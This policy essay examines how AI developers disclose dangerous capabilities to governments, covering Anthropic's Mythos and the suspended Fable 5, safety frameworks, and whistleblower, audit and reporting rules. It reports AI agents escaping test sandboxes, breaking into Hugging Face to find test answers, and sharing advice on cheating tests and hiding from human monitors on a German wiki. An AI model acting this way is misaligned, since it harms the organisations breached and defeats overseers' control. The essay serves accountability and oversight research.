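Anthropic told the US government about Mythos Preview before it told the public. Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) quotes a company official as saying that bringing the government in early "was a priority from the start". CISA and CAISI took part in the briefings, which covered attack as well as defence. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company let about 40 organisations use the model to find and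 fix flaws in their own software.

The NSA was one of them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though its parent department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. At first it reportedly used the model to check its own systems. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that the agency had moved on to looking for flaws in Microsoft's systems and was exploring offensive operations. About six Anthropic engineers were helping it on site, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026). No one has confirmed that the NSA has attacked anyone with Mythos.

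The company supplied the engineers, and neither of the two limits it had defended against the Pentagon concerned hacking, so it was hardly a victim of this. But in only about two months, a security agency went from defending itself with the model to considering attacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that the administration was meanwhile proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the civilian agency that helps companies deal with flaws.

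The programme's defensive work also produced results. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to help patch 271 flaws in Firefox. In an update on the programme, Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws now held defenders back more than finding them did. A well-funded CISA could help with that work.

The April announcement also led the administration to oversee new models, which it had previously avoided, and the executive order of June 2 followed. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model. Its safeguards passed risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, to an older, weaker model. Three days later, according to the Stimson Center, Amazon warned senior White House officials of a way around the safeguards. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including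 those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or its more restricted relative, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government did not publish the directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives its two legal grounds as a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. A foreign agent who got past Fable's safeguards would have the hacking skills that had caused concern in April. The firm accepted that the reported skills gave this fear a factual basis. But it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world, and noted that the department had long advised companies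 that using software over the internet is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the facts. The company said the directive gave no details and officials had described their evidence only verbally. As far as Anthropic could tell, the bypass was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied anyway, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

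Critics suspected that security was not the only motive. The Stimson Center noted that the directive followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and warned that officials can use the same powers to discipline companies they consider uncooperative. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no clear reason why the department had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the dispute was the reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did little to dispel the suspicion when the controls ended. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

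The evidence for political leverage is circumstantial, and some of it suggests otherwise. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious reason to want Anthropic's models withdrawn. The department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and withdrew the directive on June 30. That month it also asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit a release. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, a condition consistent with government concern about security. Officials may have had a real fear and also acted on it more quickly because the company was Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell without the department's internal records.

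The directive concerned a product already on sale, and officials acted on another company's tip, so it was not simply a punishment for candour. If Anthropic had told the government nothing in April, someone could still have found the bypass in June. But executives at a rival company might notice that the developer that had briefed officials most fully was the one that lost its two best models for more than two weeks, and decide to tell officials less.

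### Who wanted the problem fixed

Dangerous knowledge led to better defences mainly when somebody outside the attacking agency had the details and a reason of their own to act. IBM was designing DES to sell to banks, so it wanted the cipher to resist the attack. The software makers that used Mythos were fixing their own products. Microsoft also had a reason to fix Windows, but could not start until the NSA told it about EternalBlue. A developer that finds a flaw should therefore tell the maker directly rather than rely on a security agency to pass it on.

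In these cases, nobody outside the government could force a decision before the harm occurred. The NSA had no deadline for giving up EternalBlue, Szilard's petition had no route to Truman that avoided Groves, and Anthropic received no written evidence that it could challenge. A deadline, a second route to elected leaders and a duty to give reasons would each have placed little burden on the government. They might not have changed the result, especially for the bomb, since no patch could protect against it. It is also hard to separate the effect of a safeguard from the effect of the technology, because the cases are few and very different.

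The public record probably makes governments look worse than they are, because misuse is more likely to come to light than good handling. Suppose officials receive 100 reports, handle 90 of them well and misuse 10. If 5% of the good cases and half of the bad ones become public, outsiders will hear about roughly five of each and conclude that governments misuse half of what they learn. When an agency quietly reports a flaw to a product's maker, the public sees only a routine update. The public learned why IBM had designed the DES tables as it did only because academics rediscovered the attack the tables were meant to resist, and Coppersmith's explanation came twenty years after the work.

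The bias can also run in the opposite direction. EternalBlue became famous because the NSA lost control of it. Otherwise the agency might still be using it, and nobody outside would know to count it as a case. An intelligence service that successfully exploits a developer's report will leave no more public trace than one that quietly fixes the problem.

A developer therefore cannot estimate the chance of misuse from this history. It can learn more from its own earlier reports if it tracks whether software makers were told about the flaws it reported, how long the patches took, and whether officials would tell it what else they had done with the information.

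## Who can hold a developer to account for what it keeps secret

A developer that never warns the government about a dangerous capability may not have to answer to anyone, because the people who could object do not know it is keeping anything secret. If it does give the warning and an agency misuses it, the agency may eventually have to explain itself to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

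### What a company gains from silence

A company that reports a dangerous capability risks a delayed launch, nervous investors and an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. It may also lose its lead if its rivals find out.

Fines do little to change this calculation. If a report would delay a launch by four weeks, at a cost of $50 million a week, silence saves the company $200 million. If regulators catch one in ten companies that break a duty to report, the fine must exceed $2 billion for silence to cost more than it saves, on average. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, reaches $2 billion only for a company with revenue of at least about $67 billion.

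Executives also care about their reputations, and a developer that announces a frightening model also advertises its skill. But while reporting is voluntary, frank companies attract more scrutiny than evasive ones, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The race between labs adds a reason to withhold information that sounds less selfish. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives and researchers who want governments or rivals to restrain the whole field because they feel unable to slow down alone. An executive who thinks a competitor is reckless can easily come to believe that a report damaging to their own company would help that competitor.

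A secret can also give its holder a way to profit or gain power over other people. Bitcoin fell sharply after the NSA's encryption warning in December, so anyone who knew about the weaknesses beforehand could have profited by selling early. There is no evidence that anybody did. A lab with an undisclosed hacking model could use it to read its rivals' plans or its regulators' email and, in the extreme, to help its executives seize power.

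### What developers have promised to tell governments

Most leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, one of which was whether the company commits to sharing specific information with governments and other developers. On that criterion, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 did best, with 90%, and Amazon scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less.

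| Developer | Score | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | To notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, the company's basic level |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | To aim to inform unspecified authorities once a model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds and the risk to the public is "material" |
| OpenAI | 10% | To work with government and industry bodies, without specifying what it would share |

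If Anthropic had been the lab with the pathogen, its promise would have required it to tell the US government something, because such a model would surely need more than basic protection. It would not have had to provide the designs. Google DeepMind could have decided that the risk was not "material", or said that it had aimed to tell officials and failed.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI scored 10% but, like Anthropic, reported its encryption findings to the government. Companies can also rewrite their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. Anthropic's promise to notify the government predates the third version of its policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length.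 OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The possibility of a fine makes the framework's promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

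### The agents that got out

In the summer of 2026, developers discovered that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. These break-ins were accidents, whereas the pathogen lab has only a test result, but they are the best evidence so far of how quickly developers learn of a serious problem and whom they tell.

| Incident | When it began | When the company knew | Whom it told |
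|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Internet access from May 26; the break-in from July 10 | One team saw early signs in late May; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | Hugging Face and the public, July 21 |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | May | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters' sources | The European Commission, by September 7 |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | April | July 23 and 24 | The organisations, from July 27; the public, July 30 |

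While taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and the internet in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

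OpenAI told the public within about a day of connecting the attack to its own test. The long delay came earlier, when some employees had seen warning signs but the people who could have stopped the tests had not heard about them. A duty to report what "the company" knows would have to specify whose knowledge counts.

It is unclear what OpenAI told the government. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing by July 23, but does not identify who gave it. Texas congressman Casar (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any agency, and noted that its August 31 reply named none.

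Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached real systems. A misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day the review began, but the earliest incident was already about three months old. A law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would not have forced Anthropic to disclose it during those months, because nobody had checked. OpenAI's openness therefore exposed problems at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. Meta also disclosed a break-in within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

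The best evidence that OpenAI deliberately stayed silent is its handling of the German wiki incident. Its agents made more than 15,000 edits to the little-used programming site, where they swapped advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers found the edits in August. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people told them that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. It later said it had not announced the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

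*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about other cases like the one at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's reply did not answer the question. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki when it replied on August 31. A footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing them. A letter from individual members is not a subpoena, so OpenAI was free to leave their questions unanswered.

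### What regulators learned

None of this triggered California's reporting law. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, and the other covers models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably involved such deception but probably did not show the increase in catastrophic risk that the law also requires. They also object that the law is circular, because officials often need the details a report would provide to tell whether an incident signals a catastrophe. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

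The final copy of the federal government's unpublished AI testing framework contains no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The European Commission got further. Its AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had published voluntarily were insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that officials were still assessing the replies and might open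 formal investigations that month or in January.

The companies may have a good legal defence, since the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies. Some officials apparently think the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have little power over the stage when developers usually discover dangerous capabilities.

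### When an employee can tell the state

A single employee can reveal a capability that a company keeps secret. Suppose the pathogen lab's executives decide to tell nobody, and a biologist who ran the tests disagrees. The biologist could describe the capability to a federal health agency or the state attorney general's office, either of which could then demand the test results.

California law would probably protect the biologist. SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or forbid it by contract. An engineer who overheard the biologist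 would not qualify, and neither would an outside contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

Older laws cover more people but fewer kinds of secret. California protects almost any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and a federal statute lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence for the same purpose. But an American developer that hides a dangerous capability from the federal government usually breaks no law, so an engineer who reported it might have no protection.

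The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials or Congress that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect in August 2026. It covers contractors, and sometimes people who go to the press because the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from anywhere, but European law is unlikely to stop an American employer from firing an engineer in San Francisco for making one.

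Companies can also adopt their own protections for staff who raise safety concerns. Anthropic scored 90% for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The company promised to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Most of the other companies promised little or nothing.

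Outside researchers and unnamed people who spoke to Reuters made the German wiki episode public. SB 53 does not protect anyone who talks to a journalist, so the people who did most to reveal the episode may have had little legal protection.

An employee's report also breaks secrecy that a company has good reasons to keep. Even if the lab's executives have solid evidence that the government runs a secret germ weapons programme, a biologist at the lab who trusts the government more than they do could give it the designs. The biologist can limit this risk as a company can, by reporting that the capability exists and leaving out the method.

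### Evaluators, boards and courts

Outside evaluators can find what a company has missed or played down, but the company usually decides what they see. OpenAI invited two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It gave them six days of supervised access and limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, so they could not examine what the agents did in May or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. They therefore produced a detailed study of the agents' behaviour that contains very little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

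David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access. None of the twelve companies in the framework review had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Mandatory audits would reduce this dependence. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat audit proposals in several states, including Massachusetts. Under most such schemes a company would still choose and pay its auditor, as it does for its financial accounts, but it could no longer refuse an audit.

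Boards can act faster than any outsider. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand information from executives, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions. OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the July review (OpenAI 2026). At Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust receives reports on what new models can do and how the company will guard against misuse. Both arrangements are better than leaving everything to the chief executive. But directors learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise. Nothing obliges directors to tell the state what they learn, so a board that agrees with a decision to keep a secret can keep it too.

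Courts can do little until someone is harmed. Hugging Face could sue over a break-in, but nobody has a clear claim over a hidden test result alone. Once there is harm, a lawsuit could force the developer to hand over emails showing what its executives had known. That prospect gives developers a reason to warn people early, although it may also lead lawyers to advise executives to put less in writing. An attorney general does not have to wait for a victim to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He already had some influence over OpenAI, whose conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with his office, according to KQED.

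### When only officials know

Telling the government in secret does not make a developer accountable to the public. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the German wiki but would not say when it had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported before or after Reuters exposed the incident, or whether it met the deadline. If the report was late and the Commission decided to overlook the delay, the public would not know.

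California's arrangements have the same weakness. *SB 53* exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' disclosures from the state's public records law. The chair of the legislature's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with *SB 53*. Some states also restrict which other officials may see what a company reports about its internal use of models, so a warning could reach only an office that has no power to act on it.

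Confidentiality is still useful because it keeps dangerous details from attackers and lets companies report more freely. But the date of a report and the name of the office that received it would rarely help an attacker, and publishing them would let outsiders check that both the company and the office had met their deadlines. California will take a modest step in this direction in 2027, when it starts publishing anonymous annual summaries of incidents.

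A secret report to the government has one advantage over complete silence. The government keeps its own copy, which the company cannot alter even if it quietly changes its own account of what it knew.

### What a developer would owe if it stayed silent

A developer that withholds a capability could create a substitute for that second copy. At a minimum, it should keep a dated record, give reasons, submit to independent review, set a time limit and account for its decision afterwards.

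The record would describe what the model can do, when staff discovered it, who knows and what the company has decided not to share. It would leave out the method, so that a thief would gain as little as possible. The pathogen lab could prove the record's date without showing it to anyone. It would add a long random number to the document, run both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. If the lab later released the document and the random number, anyone could check that they produced the same string. With a standard 256-bit hash, finding an altered record that matched would take about 2^256 attempts, which is far beyond any computer. The string would prove that the record existed on that date, though not that it was honest or complete. The lab could publish a string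 every month, so that publishing one wouldn't reveal that it had found something.

A company that withholds a dangerous capability should give its reasons in writing. It should name the officials it distrusts, set out the evidence against them, and estimate what defenders lose by not knowing. It should also explain why even a warning that leaves out the designs would be too dangerous. Many decisions to withhold would probably fail at this point, because the company may find that it has no good reason for not calling a health agency.

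The reviewers need the right expertise and no stake in the company's sales. They must be free to warn an authority directly if the company's reasons do not persuade them, and executives must not be able to dismiss them. For example, a retired judge and two biologists could do this for the pathogen lab. The company would have to pay the reviewers, but another body could choose them and set the fee.

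The time limit should be short, since an open-weight model may have the same capability within about eight months. Sixty days seems reasonable, with an extension only if the reviewers agree. When the time runs out, the company should have to disclose unless it can justify further silence, so that it cannot keep the secret by putting off a decision. Once the danger has passed or others have found the capability, the company would give the record to the legislature and publish as much as it safely could.

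Parts of this already exist, mostly for other purposes.

| Condition | The nearest thing in force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dated record | California's regular summaries of risks from internal use; the EU's report on each model | A record of the decision not to tell |
| Reasons | The EU code, under which developers explain why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable | Reasons for keeping officials uninformed |
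| Independent review | OpenAI's board committee, Anthropic's trust, and METR by invitation | Reviewers who can go to the authorities without the company's consent |
| Time limit | The 45-day norm for software flaws; the US government's yearly review of the flaws it keeps | Any limit for AI capabilities |
| Later account | Voluntary reports such as those on the 2026 break-ins | A duty to publish one |

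No American or EU law requires all five, and no leading developer has publicly promised them. OpenAI came closest to acknowledging the gap. In September it said that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the lack of a formal policy was "the big issue" and that other labs had the same problem.

The main objection is that a government dangerous enough to justify silence could seize the record and arrest the reviewers. A developer could keep the record with a law firm abroad and choose foreign reviewers, but this would make it harder for anyone at home to hold the developer to account. A developer under a dictatorship might reasonably decide that it could not safely meet some of these conditions. An American developer in 2026 would have a much weaker case, since its reviewers would probably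 risk a subpoena rather than prison.
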